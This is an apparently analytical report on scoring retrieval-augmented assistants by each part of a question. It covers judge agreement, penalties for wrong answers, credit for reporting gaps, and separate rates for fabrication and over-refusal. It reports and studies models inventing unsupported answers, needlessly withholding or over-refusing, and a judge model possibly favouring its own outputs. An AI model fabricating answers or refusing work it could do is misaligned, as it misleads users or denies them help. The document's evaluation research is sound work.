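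Boundary accuracy is easy to misread. Since 200 of the 450 parts were uncovered, a system that withheld every answer would score 44%. Llama 3.1 8B got the same score by default while doing nearly the opposite. A system that answered every covered part perfectly and invented an answer for every uncovered part would score 56%. The other rates are needed to tell these systems apart.

Counting refusals separately from withholding also changes the measured rate of unsupported claims. Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims on 161 of the 178 uncovered parts that it did not refuse, or about 90%. If refusals had counted as withholding, the rate would have been 161 out of 200, or about 81%.

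Gap-filling varied by subject. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 40% of the gaps in the question about a family's rights and 97% in the question about automating job applications. Each figure comes from only about 40 parts.

Most of the errors that remained under the instruction were answers that overstated the source. The material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model answered the question about site rules with an unqualified "No". Where most programmes required a test score of 6.5, a reply gave 6.5 as "the score needed". In the bridge example, a committee minute might state that the bridge "is expected to open on 3 May, subject to inspection". An assistant that replies "The bridge opens on 3 May" misleads the resident, even though it has answered the right part from the right document. Searching for invented figures or counting unanswered parts would not catch this error.

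### How far to trust the grader

To check the judge, Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten responses (30 parts each) without looking at its verdicts. The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Round | Judge | Parts agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no "answer plus claim" verdict | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
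| 2, verdict added | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3, clearer rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3, clearer rules | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Both disagreements in the first round concerned answers that added something extra, so Mohammadi added the new verdict. Agreement then fell sharply. Of the twelve disagreements in round 2, five were Mohammadi's labelling mistakes, three were added claims that the judge had missed, and four were borderline. The rules written afterwards allow close paraphrase and advice that doesn't state a fact. They count a dropped qualifier as a claim, as when "may" becomes "will". Even with these rules, the disagreements in round 3 included three strengthened answers that the Haiku judge had missed and three paraphrases that Mohammadi had flagged too readily.

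People and models can easily judge whether a reply answered a given part of a question, but both have trouble judging whether it stated a claim slightly more strongly than the source did. The 2% and 8% rates of added claims in the grounded runs are therefore probably too low.

Mohammadi then had the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same responses again:

| Run | Boundary accuracy, Haiku judge | Boundary accuracy, Sonnet judge | Answers plus claims, Haiku judge | Answers plus claims, Sonnet judge |
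|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 54% | 30% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 44% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, grounded | 99% | 90% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grounded | 87% | 81% | 8% | 19% |

In the default runs, the Haiku judge put Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead of Llama by 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). Under the Sonnet judge, the difference was −2 points (95% interval −11 to 8), which doesn't show that either model was better. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, since the count of added claims rose more for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Llama when the judge changed. But the Sonnet judge found many more added claims in both models' answers, so the Haiku judge's general leniency probably explains most of the change. The finding about gap-filling was much less sensitive to the choice of judge. Under the Sonnet judge, unsupported claims fell from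 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) raises the same concern with larger models. It withheld half of the user's last message and counted how often a model still answered confidently. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, GPT-5.5 itself came second of four models, answering confidently on 14% of 50 prompts, but according to the study, the rate depends on the judge. One precaution is to use two judges and count an error only when both flag it, as Cahyono (2026) does in *Remembered as Brief*, a study of what assistants leave out. This reduces false alarms but will miss errors that only the stricter judge flags.

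### Why an ordinary faithfulness score fails

The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG, seems to take less effort than part-level verdicts, but it did not separate faulty responses from sound ones in a test by Mohammadi. The score is the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Mohammadi ran it on the 20 hand-labelled responses from the first two rounds that were not pure refusals, and asked whether each one contained at least one unsupported claim. The pilot's own judge matched the hand labels on 19 of the 20. Counting any score below 1 as a fault, RAGAS flagged all 20, so it matched only on the 15 that had an unsupported claim. No other cut-off separated those 15 from the other five.

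RAGAS counts a sentence like "I don't have that information" as unsupported, because the context doesn't contain it. In the bridge example, the reply with the invented upkeep figure and the reply with the gap report each make three statements, two of them supported, so both score 2/3. A reply that doesn't mention upkeep scores a perfect 1. A developer who optimised for this score would therefore train the system to stop reporting gaps.

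The grading prompt in *RAGBench* (2024), another RAG evaluation, avoids this by counting an admission that the context lacks the information as supported. The honest reply then scores 1. But a reply that refuses the whole question might also score 1, so this fix still requires measuring how many of the parts covered by the context the reply answered.

Mohammadi calls the study a pilot, and it is better evidence for the scoring method than for how models in general behave. One person wrote the cases, the reference material and the rubric, and did all the labelling. Both judges come from the same family of models. The hand checks covered October runs and the grounded runs, so nobody checked the 71% and 90% figures by hand. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores so close to perfect that the cases can't separate stronger models.

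### Parts that depend on each other

Mohammadi chose parts that rest on different knowledge, so that a gap in one doesn't affect the others. In many real questions, though, one part depends on another. For example, the question about the bridge's lead designer asks who it was and where that person trained. If the papers don't name the designer, a labeller who looks for each fact separately would still find "trained in Leeds" in Anna Reid's profile and wrongly mark the second part as covered. A dependent part should count as covered only if the evidence supports both that part and every earlier part it depends on.

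*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with invented news stories, so that models could not have read about the events in training. Each multi-hop question needed a linking fact and a final fact, and the researchers removed the articles containing one or both. The models chose from seven options, including one saying that the question was unanswerable. They most often failed to choose that option when only the linking fact was missing. In 69.7% to 90.7% of their errors in that condition, they chose the answer that would have been right with complete evidence. When the final fact was missing, they more often picked one of the wrong options.

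The main experiment used small, now old models of up to 32 billion parameters. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo, also old, answered 88% of the answerable multi-hop questions correctly but recognised only 25.3% of those with missing evidence. It also picked the right one of four options 53.6% of the time without any articles, so some of its correct answers may have come from clues in the options. Still, the pattern shows why a grader can't only compare the final answer with the answer key for the complete papers.

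Evidence for later steps is also harder to retrieve. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked 6,404 steps from 2,417 questions in MuSiQue. The retrieved passages were enough to answer 68.5% of first steps but only 18.5% of fourth steps. Only the longest questions have a fourth step, so some of the drop may be because those questions are harder.

When the parts of a question depend on each other, one gap can produce several errors. An assistant that invents a designer and then invents that person's university has made two unsupported claims because of one missing fact. Both matter to the resident, so both belong in the unsupported-claim rate. But a test with many long chains will then look worse than one with separate questions, so it helps to also report where each chain first went wrong. *StepGap* (2026) checks whether the claim at each step of a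 search agent's reasoning follows from the evidence gathered so far. Confidence intervals should also account for the dependence between parts. Mohammadi computed them by resampling whole cases, which avoids treating linked parts as independent evidence.

The tester should include complete chains too. In *IterCOMP* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B correctly called 96.5% of the incomplete four-step chains unanswerable, but it also called more than half of the complete ones unanswerable. On two-step chains, it was right about 71.3% of the incomplete ones and 86.5% of the complete ones. The model seems to have become more likely to call a chain unanswerable as chains got longer, whether or not anything was missing.

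The assistant can give a useful reply without inventing the missing link or withholding everything after it. It could write that the papers do not identify the lead designer but do include a profile of Anna Reid, an engineer at the design firm who trained in Leeds. Everything in this reply has a source, and it does not claim that Reid designed the bridge. A judge should mark the second part of the question as correctly withheld.

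### Should silence count as much as a gap report?

Under Mohammadi's rules, a reply that tells the resident what information is missing gets the same verdict as one that doesn't mention the gap, so a developer has no reason to prefer the first reply.

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) proposes a framework, ARGUE, that does distinguish them. An assessor lists the facts a report should contain as question-and-answer pairs called nuggets. The assessor can also write a nugget for something the reader asked for but the collection does not contain. ARGUE rewards a sentence that correctly reports this absence and penalizes one that claims an absence the assessor has not listed. If the bridge question had three nuggets, the reply that reports the gap would satisfy all three, and the silent reply only two.

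Cahyono measures omissions and silent omissions separately in a different setting, where an assistant's saved notes about a user lead it to leave out important warnings. One rate counts all answers with a missing item, and the other counts only those that also give no sign that anything is missing. A short instruction never to omit such information, and to mention any details left out, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's silent omissions from 54% of answers to 5%, but the share of answers with something missing fell only from 68% to 58%. That assistant could have supplied the missing content, while a RAG system with no upkeep figure can't, so the best it can do is say that the figure is missing.

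The simplest change to Mohammadi's scheme is to split "correct withholding" into "reported" and "silent", and leave the other verdicts as they are. To count as reported, a reply should name the missing part. The reply that refuses the whole bridge question doesn't do this, because it doesn't tell the resident that only the upkeep cost is missing. The hedged guess mentions the gap but then fills it. Of the five bridge replies, three withheld the upkeep figure correctly and only one reported the gap properly. Requiring the right reason might lower models' scores only slightly, since in the multi-hop search test by Xie and colleagues, 84.7% to 98.4% of refusals, depending on the model, identified the actual defect.

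Unnecessary withholding should be split in the same way. If the papers give the opening date, an assistant that leaves it out is unhelpful, but one that writes "The papers do not give an opening date" makes a false statement about the papers, and the resident may stop looking.

Omissions are also harder to grade, because the judge has no sentence to examine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied this in AI-written clinical notes. When a panel checked candidate errors, it upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and 6.1% of the omissions. Prompts worked better when they made the judge go through a list of items. Part-level scoring provides such a list, because the judge must give a verdict on each part of the question, such as upkeep, even if the reply doesn't mention it.

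### Other ways to divide an answer

Several evaluations score parts of an answer separately, but often to measure how complete the answer is. *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?* (2024) has a model write roughly 20 sub-questions for each complex question and sort them into core, background and follow-up. This is useful for broad questions, where the user has not spelled out everything a good answer needs. For the bridge question, the model could add sub-questions the resident never asked, such as how the council paid for the bridge, and an answer is not wrong to leave those out.

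In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025), annotators judge whether each report answers 15 questions and highlight the supporting words for every "yes". They do not check whether the information is true, so an invented upkeep cost would count as an answer. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), a test of search agents, compares each sub-answer with a reference but marks it only "correct" or "incorrect", so an agent that admits it could not find a figure gets no more credit than one that makes it up.

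TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems, uses nuggets. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), a model extracts nuggets from relevant documents and labels each one vital or okay. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that a response fully supports. A fact that no document contains has no nugget, so this score can't measure how a system handles it. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related track that uses ARGUE and also measures the share of sentences that their citations support.

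The table applies these scoring rules to the upkeep part of the bridge question. For InfoMosaic-Bench, which needs a reference answer, we assume that the true figure exists and the agent failed to find it.

| Evaluation | Unit | Invented figure | Gap report | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Part of the user's question | Error | Correct | Correct |
| ARGUE, with a nugget for the missing fact | Sentence and nugget | Penalty | Reward | Nugget missed |
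| TREC 2025 RAG, nugget score | Vital nugget | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* | Sub-question | Answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| *InfoMosaic-Bench* | Sub-answer | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

When a question lists what the user wants, each listed item is the best unit to score, because the list fixes in advance what the system has to answer or report missing. For a broad request such as "Tell me about the new bridge", nuggets are the better starting point, because somebody first has to decide what a good reply must contain. The assessor should then write nuggets for important facts missing from the documents as well as for those the documents contain.

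## Setting the penalty for wrong answers and the credit for reporting a gap

Once each part of a reply has a verdict, the tester has to decide how many points each verdict is worth. Developers tune systems to raise the score, so this choice affects what residents read. If an invented upkeep cost loses no points, an assistant that always supplies a figure will score at least as well as one that reports the gap.

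Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L.

Giving no answer scores 0, so answering pays when p − (1 − p)L is above 0, which is the same as

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

The confidence threshold, t, is 50% when the penalty, L, is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. A council that chooses the threshold first can calculate the penalty as L = t / (1 − t).

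When L is 0, the expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. An assistant with a one-in-fifty chance of guessing the upkeep cost correctly has a higher expected score if it names a figure.

Researchers write the same rule in several ways. This table shows the points for each version at a threshold of 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the version in the last row.

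| Version | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Threshold as the unit | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

All three versions make answering worthwhile above the same p, but their averages are on different scales, so a score of 0.4 under one can't be compared with 0.4 under another.

The p in the rule is the chance that the grader will mark the answer right. If the test requires answers to rest on the documents, a true figure from the model's memory counts as wrong. A high penalty also needs an accurate grader, because the grader's mistakes affect p. If a judge model rejects one right answer in ten, even a perfect assistant has a p of only 0.9, and at L = 9 it gains nothing by answering.

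### Why accuracy scores encourage guessing

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is the rule with L = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper, argued that this is one reason models make things up. In one of its examples, an open model was told to give the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

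The argument appeared in *Nature* the following year, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which divides the problem into two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts, and it may have seen them only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model at the end of this stage will invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text has no errors. The paper mentions notes of town meetings as another likely source of one-off facts, and a council's papers contain many.

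Later training can teach a model to abstain, but according to Kalai and colleagues, developers stand in the way by choosing models and training methods for their accuracy. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under accuracy scoring, and the proof doesn't require an estimate of p. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers the grader might accept, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

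Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With L = 1, o4-mini would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten widely used benchmarks from four leaderboards scored abstention in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 points while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and newer tests such as AA-Omniscience do measure hallucination. But a separate hallucination test has limited influence if better-known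 benchmarks still reward guessing.

### An early penalty: CRAG

RAG researchers were already deducting points for wrong answers in 2024. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provided 4,409 questions, along with web pages and a searchable database of facts. Human graders gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the average was called "truthfulness". The automatic version merged the top two grades, which gives the rule above with L = 1.

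Whether retrieval helped depended on the penalty for wrong answers. Without any documents, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly. With the fullest set of retrieved material, it answered 43.6% correctly and 30.1% wrongly. Truthfulness fell from 20.0% to 13.4% despite the higher accuracy, because irrelevant passages caused more errors than useful ones prevented. By these figures, retrieval was an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about 0.6 of the credit for a right one.

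The value of L can also change which product looks best. The next table shows scores for two commercial systems in the study, recalculated from the human grades with other penalties.

| System | Perfect | Minor errors | Wrong | Missing | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 66.5 | 41.5 | −8.6 |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 57.4 | 41.4 | 9.4 |

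Meta SG and ChatGPT Plus score the same at the study's own penalty for wrong answers. A buyer who minds errors more than that penalty implies would choose Meta SG, and one who minds them less would choose ChatGPT Plus. Both systems are long out of date, but the penalty can also change which of any two products ranks higher if they differ in how often they abstain.

A penalty can also produce systems that hardly answer at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRAG-MM*, adapted the benchmark to questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The 2025 KDD Cup, a competition, used this version as its test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25*, list the automatic results of the top six teams on the first task, which left between 71% and 94% of the questions unanswered. The fifth-placed system answered 4.4% of the questions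 correctly and 1.5% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. Abstaining this often was sensible under the rules, since the teams had to use Llama models with 30 seconds per answer, and few answers can have had an even chance of being right. But a system that answers one question in seventeen is of little use to someone wearing the glasses, so evaluations need to report the share of questions answered beside the penalised score.

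Grading errors also change scores more when the penalty is larger. In the competition, most teams' scores rose when people rechecked answers that the automatic judge had marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues' team gained less than others because it had given fewer wrong answers. Each correction changed an answer's score from −1 to +1, a gain of two points. At L = 3, it would add four.

### Telling the model what an error costs

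CRAG applies its penalty during scoring, and a model can't adjust to the penalty without being told about it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. The prompt might specify that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. At L = 0, the prompt instructs the model to make its best guess. Evaluators can then ask for guesses in one run and caution in another, and check whether the model changes its behaviour.

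An experiment on SimpleQA tested this with four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered both directly and with a consistency check, in which it wrote two independent answers and then judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The aim was to find which scoring rules would give a developer reason to adopt the check. Each cell below shows the average score without the check and then with it.

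| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

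Under plain accuracy, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer would reject it. With a penalty of 1 (L = 1), it raises every score, even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Most of the change in incentive therefore comes from the penalty itself rather than from announcing it. Announcing it has a smaller benefit. At L = 1, the models' direct answers scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher when the models were told the rule.

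The small gains in the "rule stated, L = 0" column come from a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense in that setting, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers.

The check still helped at the stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without it, all four models had negative average scores, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative average at L = 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt told the model to answer only above that level of confidence. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid a negative average.

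### Models respond more to credit than to penalties

Other experiments found even less response to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models adapt their abstention to changing penalties without further training. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), abstention hardly changed, but scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold afterwards to the model's stated confidence. The same paper summarises an earlier test with multiple-choice questions, in which models did refuse more as penalties grew, and made better decisions when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

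In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the credit for abstaining as well as the penalty for a wrong answer. In their standard prompt, they told the model that it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, they used a second prompt to make it guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

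With α points for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score when the probability p of being right exceeds (β + γ) / (α + β). The standard values give a threshold of 70%. The researchers then multiplied one value at a time by 100 and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The table also shows the threshold that would maximise the announced score.

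| Right / wrong / abstain | Best threshold | Wrong, of the answers given | Right answers not withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

A hundredfold penalty for wrong answers changed almost nothing, though it should have stopped GPT-5 mini from answering unless it was almost certain. A hundredfold credit for abstaining had a large effect, but a model that maximised its score would then have abstained every time. So GPT-5 mini was reacting to the announced payoffs in some way, but it wasn't using them to calculate whether to answer.

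Each element of the standard prompt affected the results. When the researchers removed the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. When they removed the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a less predictable effect across models. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and the small Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

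The full prompt was not always the best method. Zong and colleagues also ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept as many of the top ones as their prompt let through. For GPT-5 mini, this ranking separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the prompt did. The prompt did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama 3 8B, which accounts for most of the 28.7% average improvement they report.

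These questions all had answers, and the models worked from memory, so the results don't show whether announcing a credit also makes a model more willing to leave a gap in the council's papers unfilled. Still, a builder who relies on a sentence in the prompt about the penalty for errors should measure whether it changes anything. If the system can get a usable estimate of p, its software can apply the threshold. But a payoff doesn't supply that estimate, whether or not the prompt states it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

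### Who should choose L

A single penalty for all uses would be arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues note that a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also note that OpenAI's guidelines only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty L above 0 fits that ranking.

The organisation that runs the service is better placed to choose the penalty than the company that made the model. A council knows whether residents will use its figures in casual conversation or in a formal objection to the budget. It can set L by asking its officers how many right answers they would give up to prevent one wrong one. They may well want a higher L for public spending than for opening dates. *Honesty over Accuracy*, which uses a penalty of this kind in training, recommends checking the resulting rates of wrong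 answers and abstentions on development questions before settling on a value.

Whoever chooses L should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, a supplier could choose a value that puts its own system ahead, such as L = 0 for ChatGPT Plus or L = 3 for Meta SG. A published test can avoid this problem by giving the counts of right, wrong and missing answers, so that readers can calculate the score for their own L.

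Real users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are more realistic in this respect. If a service has a fixed purpose, its operator can state the rule once in the instructions that accompany every question. A general assistant has to infer the stakes from the conversation, and a test that includes the penalty in its instructions doesn't measure how well it does this.

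The three outcomes (right, wrong and abstain) also leave no place for a hedge such as "probably about £200,000", a limit the paper acknowledges. For the council's assistant, the simplest solution is to count the hedged figure as an answer, as in Mohammadi's rules. A more lenient tester could deduct less for it, but would then have to check that the hedge matches the real chance of error.

### Applying the penalty to each part

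Now suppose the bridge assistant has found the opening date, the building cost and a plan that sets aside £900,000 over five years for maintenance. It isn't clear whether the plan covers this bridge alone. The chance of being right is 0.95 for the date, 0.90 for the building cost and 0.20 for an upkeep cost of £180,000 a year. With a separate score for each part and L = 3, the expected scores for answering are:

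- Opening date: 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80
- Building cost: 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60
- Upkeep: 0.20 − 0.80 × 3 = −2.20

Answering everything yields −0.80. Giving the first two answers and leaving out the third yields 1.40, and refusing the whole question yields 0.

The ranking changes if the tester scores the question as a whole. The calculations below assume that errors in different parts are independent, so the chance that all three answers are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171.

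| Scoring rule | Answer all three | Answer two | Refuse all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part separately, L = 3 | −0.80 | **1.40** | 0 |
| Each part separately, L = 0 | **2.05** | 1.85 | 0 |
| Whole question right or not, no penalty | **0.171** | 0 | 0 |
| Whole question right or not, L = 3 | −2.32 | −3 to 0 | **0** |

All-or-nothing accuracy gives the partial answer the same score as a refusal, so a system can earn credit only by inventing the missing figure. Adding a penalty to the whole question stops the invention but makes refusal the safest reply. In the last row, the partial answer never scores higher than a refusal, though its exact score depends on the grader. It scores −3 if an incomplete reply counts as wrong and 0 if it counts as an abstention. If it counts as an abstention only when both stated facts are right, the expected score is −0.435.

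Separate scores are necessary, but the second row shows that they aren't sufficient without a penalty. The penalty can be approximate. An answer is worth giving when L is below p / (1 − p), which is 0.25 for the upkeep figure, 9 for the building cost and 19 for the date. The partial answer is therefore the best reply for any L between 0.25 and 9. If one officer thinks an error is twice as bad as a right answer is good, and another thinks it is five times as bad, both would still want the same reply.

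### When one invention voids the whole answer

Some testers give work no credit if it contains an invented fact. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, does this in its version of a test by the legal AI company Harvey. Agents complete 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing contracts for a merger, and judges check each document against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes the original scoring, in which a task passed only if it met every criterion. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also compares the work with the source documents and gives a task zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred.

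When the parts of a question earn separate credit, the voiding rule sets its own threshold for answering an uncertain part. Suppose two of three parts are certain to be right. Leaving out the third earns 2 points. Answering it earns 3 points with probability p and nothing otherwise, so answering has the higher expected score when 3p > 2, or p > 2/3. This is the same threshold as for L = 2, because a wrong third answer loses the two points already earned. With nine certain parts, the threshold for a tenth is 90%, so the rule becomes stricter as the answer gets longer. Under this rule, the partial answer is the best reply to the bridge question, with an expected score of 1.71 points compared with 0.513 for answering everything.

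The rule gives the same score for one invented detail as for five, so an assistant that has probably already made one mistake has less reason to avoid making more. A long report with one false detail gets the same zero as one that is false throughout.

By contrast, the headline score of Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 still gives credit only when a response meets every criterion. If the bridge question were one of its tasks and a criterion required the upkeep cost, an honest partial answer would score zero, the same as an invented figure, so a model would lose nothing by guessing and might be right. The hallucination check discourages inventions in work that would otherwise pass, such as an added claim that the bridge came in "within budget". To discourage guesses at missing facts as well, the criteria must be written so that reporting the gap satisfies them wherever the documents lack the answer.

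The check affects the ranking. On the leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the individual criteria, the most of the top fifteen systems, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and came tenth with a score of 8.9%. Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4%, averaged 0.03 hallucinations and came first with 20.8%.

### Credit for reporting the gap

So far, the assistant earns 0 for leaving out the upkeep cost whether or not it tells the resident that the figure is missing. To reward the gap report, the tester can follow ARGUE and give a credit a when the evidence really is absent and deduct a charge m when it isn't. If q is the probability that the evidence is absent, a gap report has an expected score of qa − (1 − q)m. Answering is better than reporting a gap when

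p − (1 − p)L > qa − (1 − q)m.

If both sides are negative, the assistant does best to do neither.

For the upkeep cost, let q be 0.75. The remaining 5% is the chance that the papers do contain the figure but the assistant has misread it. With L = 3, a = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the gap report is worth 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.20. Giving the two answers and reporting the gap now scores 1.60, compared with 1.40 for giving the two answers and saying nothing about the upkeep cost.

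The charge for falsely reporting a gap matters most when the assistant is unsure about something that the papers do contain. Suppose one paper puts the building cost at £14.2 million and another at £15.9 million. The assistant's preferred figure has a 70% chance of being right, and there is only a 10% chance that the papers give no valid cost at all. Answering has an expected score of −0.20. Without the charge, reporting that the papers give no cost has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is better than silence even though the report will be false nine times out of ten. On any part, the expected score for reporting a gap would never be lower than for silence, because qa can't be negative. An assistant tuned to this score would therefore report a gap wherever it wasn't sure enough to answer, and a larger credit would lead it to replace sound answers too. With a charge of 0.1, the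 expected score for reporting a gap in this example falls to −0.06, which is worse than silence.

A reply that gives both figures and their sources should score above 0. If the assistant can't be that specific, it can reply "I could not confirm the cost", which makes no claim about what the papers contain. That reply can score 0, the same as silence, or slightly more because it alerts the resident to the gap.

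If the assistant always reads the evidence correctly when it is there, then p = 1 − q, and setting the penalty for a false gap report at m = a / L keeps the threshold for answering at L / (1 + L). The expected score is higher for answering above that threshold and for reporting a gap below it. The values a = 0.3 and m = 0.1 follow this formula for L = 3. A council that worries about residents giving up their search after a false gap report can set m higher, which makes "I could not confirm" the best reply at middling confidence. Setting a to 1 and m to 1/3 lets a perfect reply earn full marks whether or not the papers have gaps.

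The value of q also depends on how much the gap report claims. It should be much lower for a statement that the council has no upkeep figure than for a statement that the retrieved papers don't contain one. A grader who gives both the same credit rewards the assistant for claiming more than it has checked.

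## Measuring invented answers and needless refusals together

A penalised score combines invented answers and needless refusals in one number, so a developer can't tell from it which of the two to fix. Separate rates make this clear, but many evaluations report only one or two of them. A system can then look good on a reported rate because it does badly on an unreported one.

### Five counts and the figures made from them

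Apart from safety refusals, every part of a test falls into one of five groups. If the papers cover the part, the assistant answers it correctly (R), answers it wrongly (W) or needlessly withholds an answer (N). If they don't, it either fabricates an answer (F) or leaves the gap unfilled (G). T is the total number of parts. The table gives hypothetical results for two assistants on the same 200 parts, 120 of them covered by the papers. Bold marks the better rate.

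| Figure | Formula | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | R | 108 | 84 |
| Wrong answers | W | 8 | 2 |
| Needlessly withheld | N | 4 | 34 |
| Fabricated | F | 32 | 4 |
| Gaps left open | G | 48 | 76 |
| Coverage | (R + W + F) / T | 74.0% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy | R / T | **54.0%** | 42.0% |
| Precision among answers | R / (R + W + F) | 73.0% | **93.3%** |
| Abstention recall | G / (F + G) | 60.0% | **95.0%** |
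| Abstention precision | G / (N + G) | **92.3%** | 69.1% |
| Abstention F1 | 2G / (2G + N + F) | 72.7% | **80.0%** |
| Over-refusal rate | N / (R + W + N) | **3.3%** | 28.3% |
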